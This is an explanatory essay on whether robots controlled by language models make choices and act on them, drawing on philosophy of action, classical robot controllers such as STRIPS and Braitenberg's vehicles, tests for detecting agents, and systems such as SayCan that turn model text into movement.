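# Whether a robot run by a language model makes choices and acts on them

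## What it means to choose and to act

A robot run by a language model is a machine whose movements depend on text that a neural network generates. This network, the language model, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text given the text so far, and uses these probabilities to produce sentences one piece at a time. A language model by itself produces only text, but engineers now connect such models to wheels, arms and laboratory equipment, so the text can cause movement. This raises the question of whether the machine chooses what it does and acts on that choice. Most of the concepts for answering this question come from philosophy, which usually applies them to human beings.

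Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot in a hallway to bring a sponge. The language model receives the request along with information from the robot's camera and writes "go to the kitchen". Other software converts the words into a destination, and motors drive the wheels. The motors are actuators, devices that turn a signal into a physical effect. The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it receives to what it does next. Engineers may program this rule by hand or train it from examples. If new camera images alter the steering during the drive, the robot is using feedback, which is information about the results of a movement that returns in time to change the next one.

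In ordinary speech, we would say that the robot decided to look in the kitchen and went there. Computer scientists talk this way too. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) points out that the field's standard textbook, by Russell and Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that perceive and act, but does not defend the premise that artificial systems are agents. By that definition, anything with sensors and a policy is an agent, presumably including a thermostat, so the textbook cannot settle whether the sponge robot chose anything.

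Suppose a child shoves the robot and it rolls down the hallway into the kitchen. Its wheels turn and it ends up where it would have if it had driven there, but nobody would say that it chose to go. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. Wong contrasts raising a hand in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and a deliberate kick with the knee-jerk reflex. With healthy adults, the only question is which movements are actions, but with a robot we must first ask whether it can act at all. If it cannot, then driving to the kitchen is no more its own doing than rolling there after the shove.

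### Acting for a reason

The usual account of action in English-language philosophy goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 article by Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, its core is that something a person does is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. On this view, these are two descriptions of one event. Alerting the burglar is something you did, even though you didn't mean to, because the same event was intentional as turning on the light. If the sponge robot frightens the cat on its way down the hallway, that could count as the robot's action only if its movement is intentional under some other description, such as "going to the kitchen".

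Anscombe and Davidson both explain "intentionally" through reasons. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from its own point of view. A language model answers this question fluently. If asked why it is heading for the kitchen, the sponge robot may well write that people keep sponges by the sink. But the dispute is over whether this answer expresses the robot's own point of view or is only a plausible sentence, so Davidson's version is more useful here.

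For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some outcome and a belief about how to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch turns it on. Davidson also claimed that the reason must cause the action. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he recalls that his 1963 article was a reaction against a widely accepted doctrine that reasons explain actions in some non-causal way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the main argument for his claim, which is that a person can have many reasons for doing what she did, although only one of them is the reason she did it. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want a sponge and may also want to get away from a dull conversation. Both desires make sense of the walk, but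 if she went only because of the second, the difference between them must be that the second caused the walk and the first did not.

Anscombe did not accept this causal part, and the account of action through intention does not depend on it, but most philosophers of action have sided with Davidson. The claim matters a great deal for machines that write, because a sentence such as "sponges are usually near the sink, so I will try the kitchen" can make perfect sense of the robot's drive without having played any part in causing it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, applies Davidson's distinction to such systems. It defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Establishing agency in this sense requires causal evidence that the objective organises the behaviour, but not human-like consciousness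 or a metaphysical theory of free will. Such evidence is hard to get, and none of the paper's own experimental designs could show that an objective had emerged from the model, because an objective that came entirely from outside the model would produce the same behaviour.

Causation alone is still not enough for action. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to be rid of his weight by letting go. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. It caused the movement he intended, but the movement happened to him and was not something he did. The same can happen with a robot. Suppose that writing the sentence "go to the kitchen" drains a weak battery, a brake that needs current to hold then releases, and the robot rolls down a sloping hallway to the kitchen. The text caused the robot to reach the place named in the text, but the text's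 meaning played no part in how it got there. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the most serious and persistent problem for the causal theory. In 1963 Davidson had hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later he concluded that freedom to act, although a causal power, cannot be defined without the notion of intention. One natural remedy is to require guidance, which means that the system itself corrects a movement while it is under way.

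### Agency without full intentions

Beliefs, desires and intentions are demanding requirements for agency. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has none of them, as far as anyone knows, but it seems to be doing something. Tyler Burge proposes a notion of primitive agency for such cases. According to Wong, an organism acts in Burge's sense when the whole organism behaves in a coordinated and functional way and the behaviour comes from its central capacities, not merely from one of its parts. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) propose a different notion, minimal agency, which requires a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchange with them according to a norm of its own. In the simplest organisms, that norm is to go on existing.

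Of these weaker notions, Burge's is perhaps easier for the robot to meet, since it does not require reasoning. Minimal agency is harder for it to meet, because the system must maintain itself through a metabolism, and Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that artificial systems do not have even minimal agency. A robot could therefore write an excellent argument for looking in the kitchen and still lack the minimal agency that a bacterium has. The two notions are drawn from different features of living things, so there is no single scale of agency on which every system can be ranked.

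### Goals, alternatives and control

A checklist makes the question easier to work with. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines free will by three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
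- **Causal control:** those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List uses "free will" to mean what a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. His three conditions require less than the term suggests, since they demand neither a power to break the laws of nature nor control over everything that formed one's character. They can serve just as well as an account of choosing something and acting on the choice.

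"Intentional" in the first condition is a philosopher's term for states that are about something. For List, a belief represents how the world is, and a desire represents an outcome to be reached or ranks several such outcomes. The sponge robot would need a state that represents sponges as being in the kitchen and a state that represents the sponge's delivery as the outcome to reach. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that systems of this general type have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts, partly because some of them store what they have observed and what they want as English sentences in a memory file. Someone who ties belief to the way a human mind is built may still disagree, because the inner workings of these systems are so different from ours.

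*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that in a purely conversational language model there is no strong distinction between acting and speaking. If the model asserts one thing and then the opposite, nothing else it does shows which it believes. A robot also moves, and its movements can conflict with what it writes, as when it writes "the sponge is in the kitchen" and then drives to the bathroom. These movements give an observer more evidence than a chat transcript would, though they do not prove that the robot has beliefs.

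To have alternatives, the sponge robot would need at least two courses of action open to it, such as going to the kitchen, going to the bathroom, or staying put and asking where the sponges are. Some philosophers think choice does not require alternatives. Daniel Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who allegedly told his judges that he could do no other, yet whose stand we regard as free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by giving up his values, which he was unwilling to do. On this reading, someone with a very firm preference still has alternatives. Similarly, a robot that always tries the kitchen first when someone wants a sponge may still be able to go elsewhere.

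### Testing control on the sponge robot

List spells out control as two counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had things been different. His example is a committee member who raises an arm to vote. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down; with the same intention in other similar circumstances, it would have gone up as well. For the robot they become:

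1. If the robot did not have the goal of going to the kitchen, it would not drive there.
2. If the robot had that goal in other similar circumstances, it would drive there too.

An engineer can test whether the goal affects where the robot goes by replacing "go to the kitchen" with "go to the bathroom" and leaving everything else the same. If the robot now goes to the bathroom, the goal made a difference. If it still goes to the kitchen, perhaps because a fixed cleaning route takes it there at that hour, the goal had no effect. Deleting the instruction is a worse test, as the weak battery example shows. Without any text, the battery doesn't drain and the robot stays where it is, so the content of the instruction seems to matter. But an instruction to go to the bathroom would have drained the battery just as much, and the robot would still have ended up in the kitchen.

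To test the second counterfactual, the engineer keeps the robot's goal fixed and changes its surroundings, for example by putting a chair in the hallway, running the robot in evening light, or starting it in the bedroom. The counterfactual covers only similar surroundings, and it is hard to say which ones count as similar. A locked kitchen door should not count against the robot, just as a broken arm does not show that the committee member lacks control of it on other days. But if the robot reaches the kitchen only from one spot in the hallway and only at noon, its goal explains very little about where it goes. No sharp boundary separates these cases, and List accepts that the extent of control varies from system to system.

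The result also depends on which state one tests. Candidates include the person's request, the line of text the model wrote, and some pattern of activity inside the network. If the inner pattern produces both the text and the movement, changing the text doesn't change the movement, so the text fails the test, but the inner pattern may still pass.

The exact electrical state of the chips is too fine-grained to be the cause that made the difference. If one number in the network had differed in its last decimal place, the robot would very likely have gone to the kitchen anyway, so its going did not depend on that exact state. List makes the same point about neurons and the raised arm. The chips carry out the process, but the goal can still be the right thing to cite in explaining the drive.

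Something can satisfy both counterfactuals without being an agent, as the position of a wall switch does with respect to a lamp. Control in List's sense also requires that what makes the difference be a belief, a goal or something that plays the same role, so the third condition depends on the first.

### Three ways to mean it

"The robot chose the kitchen" can be convenient shorthand. People say that detergent cleans stains and that volcanoes destroy villages, and Wong describes sceptics who treat all talk of machines doing things as the same mere manner of speaking. If the sponge robot worked from a short table that paired each household object with a room, the sentence would be shorthand in this sense, because anyone could replace it with the relevant line of the table and lose nothing.

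A stronger claim is that one needs the word "choice" to explain what the robot does. Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system by ascribing to it beliefs, goals and a rational choice among options. One can also predict a system from physics or from what its designers built it to do, and for a thermostat those methods suffice. List applies the same standard to a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best. He declines to credit it with choice because a rule that assigns to each position the next one describes it equally well. An earlier version of his paper (List, 2024) required that the language of choice be indispensable, while the later text requires good explanatory reasons for it. The later requirement is easier to defend in practice, since hardly anyone can prove that no other explanation exists, but it also lets more machines qualify as making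 choices.

Finally, the sentence may be literally true. For Dennett this adds nothing, because having beliefs and goals just means being a system that one can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing them. Most defenders of the causal theory of action are realists, who hold that the ascription is correct only if the right internal states are there. List agrees with the realists about what agency is, but he looks for it as Dennett does, treating the need to explain a system's behaviour in terms of choice as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Such evidence can mislead. Heider and Simmel showed in 1944 that people readily see purpose in geometric shapes that move about on a screen, and Wong thinks that we would stop calling a system an agent, even if it behaved perfectly, if we found nothing inside it that could support the description.

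Experiments on robots bear most directly on the explanatory claim, because they can test whether the goal predicts the movement better than a simpler rule does. The literal claim also requires a theory of belief and desire, and philosophers do not agree on one.

### Consciousness and responsibility

None of the three conditions mentions experience. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A system might choose and control its actions without having experiences, and a purely passive being might have experiences without choosing anything. He acknowledges that some philosophers think agency itself requires consciousness, but he prefers definitions that leave that question open. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers of science in Tehran, objects that an ambiguity in his framework's structure lets functional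 autonomy pass for free will. The objection has some force against using the term "free will", but less against the narrower question of whether the sponge robot picked the kitchen and drove there because of that choice, since functional autonomy is a good part of what we want to know in that case.

List holds that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which animals arguably lack even though they choose and act. If the sponge robot breaks a vase on the way to the kitchen, it may have chosen its route, but anyone who wants the vase replaced will have to hold someone else responsible.

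## How scripted, reactive and planning robots work

Engineers built robots that found their way around rooms and pushed boxes decades before anyone used a language model to control one. We can compare the sponge robot with those robots' controllers, the programs or circuits that turn information into movement. If a much simpler controller would have made the same drive to the kitchen, the drive alone is weak evidence of choice.

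### Replaying stored positions

A script is a fixed sequence of movements that does not depend on what happens while it runs. The standard example is an arm that welds car bodies. A technician guides the arm through the job once and stores its joint angles at each point where it should stop or weld. In production, the controller moves the joints to each stored set of angles in order and turns on the welding current at the points marked for welding. It repeats the same sequence for each car.

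If a car body arrives five centimetres too far to the left, the arm welds in the wrong place, because the stored angles contain no information about the car. The arm does use feedback to control its joints: a sensor measures each joint's angle, and a small circuit drives the motor until that angle matches the stored one. This corrects for a heavy tool or a stiff joint, but not for a misplaced car. A machine can follow a script at one level and use feedback at a lower one, and most robots mix types of control in this way.

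### Reacting to sensors

A reactive controller maps current sensor readings directly to movements, without representing future outcomes. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some very simple ones as thought experiments in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One design has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels, and more light on a sensor makes the connected motor turn faster. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and goes faster as it gets closer. The two versions differ only in their wiring, though someone who sees only their movements might call the first timid and the second aggressive.

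Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built working robots on a related principle in the 1980s. He stacked simple controllers in layers that all ran at the same time. The bottom layer moved the robot away from anything nearby, the next made it wander, and a further layer made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override the output of a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. The robot had no central model of the room for testing plans.

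*LLMs and the Human Condition* (Wallis, 2024) gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an everyday example of a reactive robot. It moves around a room at random and turns away when it touches a chair or a cat. A robot that maps the room before cleaning has trouble when the cat moves. Wallis recalls that early football robots waited for the ball to stop before deciding what to do.

Wallis also thinks that people make most of their decisions reactively. When he is hungry, he goes to the refrigerator, the handle prompts him to open it, and he notices a packet of gnocchi. Afterwards he explains his behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, although he suspects that they had little to do with causing it. This is a proposal, not an experimental result. If he is even partly right, anyone who denies that a robot acts merely because its controller is reactive must also deny that people act in much of what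 they do, such as cooking.

### Holding a value steady

A thermostat is a feedback regulator, a device that keeps a measured quantity close to a set value. With the dial at 20 degrees, it might turn the heater on when the room falls to 19.5 and off when the room reaches 20.5. The heater changes the temperature, the sensor measures the change, and the new reading determines what the switch does next.

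A thermostat also fits the definition of a reactive controller, since it does not represent the future. Unlike Braitenberg's vehicles, it stores a target that a person can change without changing the rule. The target is a little like a desire, in that it specifies an outcome that the device works to bring about. But a thermostat contains no description of what heating does. It closes a switch when the measured temperature is below the target, and whether this warms the room depends on what is connected to the switch.

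### Searching before moving

A classical planner does contain such descriptions. It searches a symbolic model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The best-known early example controlled Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers at SRI in California worked on from 1966 through 1972. According to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), the robot could perform tasks that required planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects.

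Shakey's planning program was called STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described its design before they had finished the program. STRIPS represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a". For everything the robot can do, people write a description called an operator. The operator for pushing an object from one place to another has these parts:

- **Preconditions:** the object and the robot are both at the starting place.
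- **Delete list:** the statements that the object and the robot are at the starting place, which the push makes false.
- **Add list:** the statements that the object and the robot are at the destination, which the push makes true.

STRIPS assumes that everything an operator does not mention stays as it was. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit rules for this, such as a rule that objects stay put while the robot drives around, and had to prove repeatedly that nothing relevant had changed. Specifying what an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. The STRIPS assumption saves a great deal of searching, but it leaves out changes that the robot does not cause, such as a person moving a box.

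Nilsson and Fikes work through an example with the robot at place a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is for B to be at k and for C to be somewhere other than c. The search goes roughly like this:

1. STRIPS checks whether the goal already follows from its statements about the world. It does not, so the program looks for operators whose add lists would reduce the difference. Pushing C somewhere and pushing B to k both would, and each becomes a branch of a search tree.
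2. On the branch that pushes C, the robot must first be at c. Driving from a to c would put it there, and the robot is already at a, so STRIPS computes what the world would be like after that drive.
3. In this new model the robot can push C. STRIPS leaves the destination open for the moment.
4. B still has to get to k, and pushing it requires the robot to be at b. The robot ends up wherever it pushes C, so STRIPS fills in b as C's destination.

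The resulting plan is to drive to c, push C to b, and push B to k. Nobody wrote this sequence into the program, and it cleverly uses the first push to bring the robot to the second object. However, a person would notice that B is still at b when C arrives. The example includes a rule that one object cannot be in two places, but no rule that two objects cannot be in the same place. STRIPS can only compare outcomes as its model represents them, so it could not detect this problem.

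The robot does not move during this search. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish operators, which change the model during planning, from the routines that drive the motors. Shakey's driving routine planned a path within a room and made limited corrections along the way, according to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, lecture notes from Williams College. A separate program, PLANEX1, supervised the whole plan. It executed only the steps still necessary for the task, repeated steps that had failed, and started a new search when the plan could no longer work (Fikes, 1971, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*).

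This made Shakey more flexible than a welding arm. While driving, it had low-level feedback and a collision detector, but it could not take up a new goal. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson acknowledged in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972) that research had centred on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments.

### Why "programmed" does not mean "unable to compare"

Shakey did what people programmed it to do, yet it also chose its actions, at least in a simple sense. People wrote its operators, its search method and the routines that moved its wheels, but its planner, STRIPS, produced plans that none of them had written. It computed what different actions would lead to and kept a sequence that led to the goal.

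STRIPS is a hand-written program that computes outcomes, but a trained system can be purely reactive. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well even without searching ahead. Training set the numbers in this network, so nobody programmed its moves, but without search it maps a board position straight to a move.

For the question of choice, how a controller selects its movements matters more than who wrote its rules. A system that represents two courses of action and their results has something to select between. STRIPS does this only in a limited way. It ranks unfinished branches by estimates such as how many goals remain, and stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, without checking whether another plan would have a better result. Searching also doesn't settle whether a system chooses, since List's chess computer searches too and he declines to say that it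 chooses.

### Testing whether a system adapts

We may be able to test whether a controller moves for the sake of an outcome even if we cannot read its program. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing what a system's actions lead to and seeing whether it behaves differently once it has had a chance to register the change. The paper defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

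Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter now moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The same happens if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25, since the mouse then usually ends up on the side it did not choose. If the mouse changes direction in both cases, its decision depends on what its movement leads to.

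Two further interventions help identify the mouse's goal. The first is to stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to getting the cheese. The second is to ensure that the mouse's decision affects nothing that follows. The cheese's location should then stop affecting the decision, because the mouse gains nothing from either direction. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would still respond to where the cheese is.

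The researcher selects a set of variables and runs experiments on them, including some that change the rules governing the variables. From the results, the method produces a diagram that marks each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and shows which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible decision in every situation, which will rarely be true of a real robot.

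*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws on the same idea to define what it calls functional agency, which depends on what a system does, regardless of whether it experiences anything. This definition can be applied to machines, but it still gives some odd results.

A thermostat connected to a cooler will go on cooling a cold room, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error using a numerical reward. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do. The training process is then an agent, but the trained policy in general is not. Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, because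 simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is less helpful for deciding whether a robot is making choices now, because it attributes most of the robot's goal-directedness to the people and processes that made it.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If a model of a vacuum cleaner leaves out the battery's charge, the method may label being at the dock as the goal, when it is only a means of charging. The method can also miscount agents. In one example, a human and a robot share a goal, and the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues recognise this error, which arises because the example violates one of their assumptions.

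### Testing which description fits better

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that needs no intervention. It uses a record of a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. Describing the system as a device means specifying how it responds to each input, while describing it as an agent means specifying a goal and assuming that the system mostly does what best serves that goal. The test can therefore be used to calculate when Dennett's intentional stance is worth adopting.

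Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent | record) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>agent</sub> is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the recorded outputs given the inputs, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same average for the device descriptions. A description scores well if it makes the observed behaviour likely without also covering many other behaviours.

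They tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions determine the next move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, which gives about 10<sup>14</sup> devices even without random errors. The agent descriptions have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allow for some mistakes. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of *M*, so a lower score means a better fit.

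| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
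| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's behaviour, because that balloon is hard to reach through simple reactions.

The triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent only if the observer allows for occasional changes of goal, as Orseau and colleagues did. Otherwise, the agent score rises to 92.1 and the device description fits better. The test has no third category, so it classes the random path as a device with a probability of 92 percent, although neither description explains the path well.

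Thermostats are a borderline case under this test, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network is entirely reactive, yet the test favours calling it an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than its mechanical description, a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the frozen network would probably not be an agent, because it would keep making the same moves if the rules changed so that those moves lost.

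Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. First, the approach uses only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify something accidentally optimal, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent. Second, if a system has very few possible behaviours, the mechanical description is already so short that adding a goal cannot make it shorter. The sponge robot's single trip to the kitchen would be such a case if we recorded only which room it went to. Both objections seem right to me as far as they go, but an observer often has only a record of what the robot did and cannot change the effects of its actions.

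### A vacuum cleaner and its dock

The differences between these controllers are easier to see if they all have the same job, which here is getting a vacuum cleaner to its dock to charge. On an ordinary day, all the designs below could take the same path there, and the test of Orseau and colleagues would return the same probability for each if given only a record of that path.

One of three things could now change: someone could move the dock across the room, a fault could make docking drain the battery, or the owner could decide that the cleaner should wait by the front door.

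| Controller | The dock moves | Docking drains the battery | The goal becomes the front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Script:** replays a fixed series of drives and turns | Goes to the old place until people reprogram it | Keeps docking until people reprogram it | People must reprogram it |
| **Reactive controller:** steers towards a light on the dock | Adapts while running, if the light is in view | Keeps docking until people rewire it | People must rewire it or put a light by the door |
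| **Feedback regulator:** reduces its distance from a stored position | Goes to the old place until someone enters the new position | Keeps docking until someone changes the position | Adapts once someone enters the door's position |
| **Classical planner:** searches for a way to charge the battery | Adapts while running, if sensors or people update its map | Keeps docking until people correct its description of docking, then looks for another way to charge | Adapts while running, once it receives the new goal |
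| **Trained policy, frozen:** maps camera images to movements | Adapts while running, if training covered many dock positions | Keeps docking until people retrain it | People must retrain it, unless the goal is one of its inputs |
| **Language-model robot (hypothesis):** receives images and text | Should adapt while running, once images or text show the new position | Should stop docking while running, once it receives the information that docking drains the battery | Should adapt while running, once it receives the new instruction |

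The reactive cleaner handles the moved dock as well as the planner does, and perhaps faster, but its policy has not changed. The same wiring still turns it towards the same light. Raising its wheels off the floor shows this, because the wheels still respond whenever someone moves the light, even though steering can no longer bring the cleaner closer to the dock. The last intervention on the mouse would expose this kind of reflex.

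The drained battery is a better test of whether the cleaner docks to charge, but it works only if charging is the goal. If a planner's stated goal is just "be at the dock", nothing in that goal would make it stop docking when the battery drains.

Even a planner with the right goal does not detect the fault itself. A supervising program like PLANEX1 could detect that docking had failed to charge the battery and repeat the step. If it then started a new search, the planner would probably produce a plan that included docking again, because its operator for docking would still list a charged battery as an effect. Someone has to correct that operator. This is reprogramming, but the person only has to correct the description of what docking does, not specify where the cleaner should go instead. The planner can work that out if its model includes another way to charge. With the script, people have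 to supply the new movements themselves.

A language-model robot might accept the same correction in the form of an ordinary sentence. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to inform, through natural language, about a change in what their actions do, which is one reason their method classifies humans as agents so reliably. The network inside the robot may be as frozen as any other trained policy. If "policy" means the network's complete mapping from text and images to outputs, the sentence changes only an input. If it means how the robot responds to a low battery after receiving the sentence, the policy may well change while the robot is running. Experimenters have to choose between these definitions before the experiment, because otherwise either result could pass for a success.

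An experimenter could tell the robot that docking now drains the battery, give it another way to charge, and watch where it drives. In a control run, the experimenter would instead tell it that docking now switches off a lamp. A robot that avoids the dock in both runs may be reacting to any report of a fault. If the robot writes a sensible paragraph about the drained battery and then docks anyway, it has not adapted its movement.

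## How a language model's text becomes movement

Engineers have turned language models' output into motor signals in three main ways. The model scores the skills on a fixed list, writes commands that other programs carry out, or outputs the movements themselves as numbers. These designs differ in where in the system one course of action is selected over another, and in how much is determined without the language model.

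### Scoring a list of skills

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless to a robot that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that avoids this problem by having the model score skills that people have listed beforehand instead of writing its own suggestions.

The Google team's robot had a wheeled base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper, and it worked in an office kitchen. The team defined 551 skills, such as picking up a particular object or driving to the table. Each skill had a short text description, a trained policy that maps camera images to movements while the skill runs, and a value function. The value function is a network that estimates, from the current camera image, how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot starts it now. "Pick up the apple"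 gets a high value when an apple is in front of the robot and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty room.

A language model can compute the probability of a whole phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. SayCan does this for every description on the list, given the person's request and the steps taken so far. It then calculates

score = *p*(description | request, steps so far) × *p*(success | current situation, description)

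and runs the skill with the highest score. The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the value function.

Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense if a skill that fails brings the robot no closer to fulfilling the request, and a skill that succeeds brings it closer with the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description. The second assumption is only approximate. If a person wants a sponge brought and a can thrown away, the robot can make progress by starting with either job, but the model has to divide its probability between them. The scores are therefore better for ranking skills than for estimating the chance of progress.

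Suppose the sponge robot had only three skills and someone has just asked for a sponge. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find sponge | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Pick up sponge | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Go to table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The robot starts looking for the sponge. It would have done so even without the value function, because the language model gave that action the highest probability. But if the model had given 0.5 to picking up the sponge and 0.4 to finding it, the scores would have been 0.05 and 0.36, and the robot would still have looked first, because no sponge was within reach.

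Once the robot has found the sponge, SayCan adds "find sponge" to the text and scores the whole list again. The language model might now give "pick up sponge" 0.85, and with the sponge in view the value function might give it 0.8, for a score of 0.68. This continues until the highest-scoring entry is "done". The software calls the language model once for each skill the robot carries out. While a skill is running, its own policy steers the gripper and the wheels and determines when to stop.

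A line of ordinary code selects the skill with the largest product. SayCan makes no random draw at this point, so the same request in the same situation should lead to the same skill.

SayCan predicts less far ahead than STRIPS, the planner that controlled Shakey. It estimates whether the next skill will succeed, but it does not compute what the kitchen will be like afterwards or compare whole plans. It puts finding the sponge before picking it up because the language model has learned from text that people do things in that order, and because the value function for picking up the sponge is low when no sponge is in view.

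Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions and had three people rate each result. In a mock kitchen, the system selected a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of the instructions and carried out 74 percent successfully. In a real kitchen, these figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the value functions, the rate of correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67 percent. The drop was largest, from 64 to 18 percent, on eleven instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current state of the robot and the kitchen. Without the language model, when the team gave the full instruction directly to a skill policy, the robot completed none of the 101 tasks.

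A weakness of this design is that the language model is not given the result of each skill. If the robot drops the sponge on the way, the text still lists "pick up sponge" among the steps taken, and only the value functions can reflect that the gripper is empty. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails or the surroundings change.

In another version, the model wrote an explanation before the scoring. When a person asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and this sentence was added to the text used for scoring. The version without explanations had trouble with requests containing "not" or "without", and the written explanation helped.

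### Observing, reasoning and issuing commands

A more flexible design lets the model write its own commands and returns the results to it as text. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a simulated robot in a home. The model receives a description of where the robot is and what is nearby, writes some reasoning, and calls one of several tools. Each tool is a program that the model starts by writing its name and a few details, such as a destination. The program runs and reports whether it succeeded, and the model continues from there.

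Four of these tools let the model observe the robot's surroundings or control its movement. Look-Around lists the robot's location and nearby objects. Move-To drives the robot to a place on a map, using a standard route-finding algorithm called A*. Grab moves the arm to an object and picks it up, and Place puts it down. Other tools let the model write notes to itself, search its records of earlier tasks, and end the task with a report.

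Here is how the sponge robot might work in such a loop. This trace is also invented.

| Text the model receives | Reasoning it writes | Command it issues |
|---|---|---|
| Request: bring a sponge. The robot is in the hallway. | Sponges are usually near the sink, so I will try the kitchen. | Move to the kitchen |
| Arrived in the kitchen. | I need to know what is here. | Look around |
| On the counter: a kettle and two mugs. | There is no sponge here. The bathroom is the next likely place. | Move to the bathroom |
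| Failed: no open path to the bathroom. | The door is probably closed, and I cannot open doors. | Ask someone to open the bathroom door |

Nobody programmed the robot to switch from the kitchen to the bathroom, or to ask for help after the failed drive. Shaji and colleagues point out that their system does not force the model to make a new plan when something fails. If the model does make one, it is because the failure message is now part of the text it continues.

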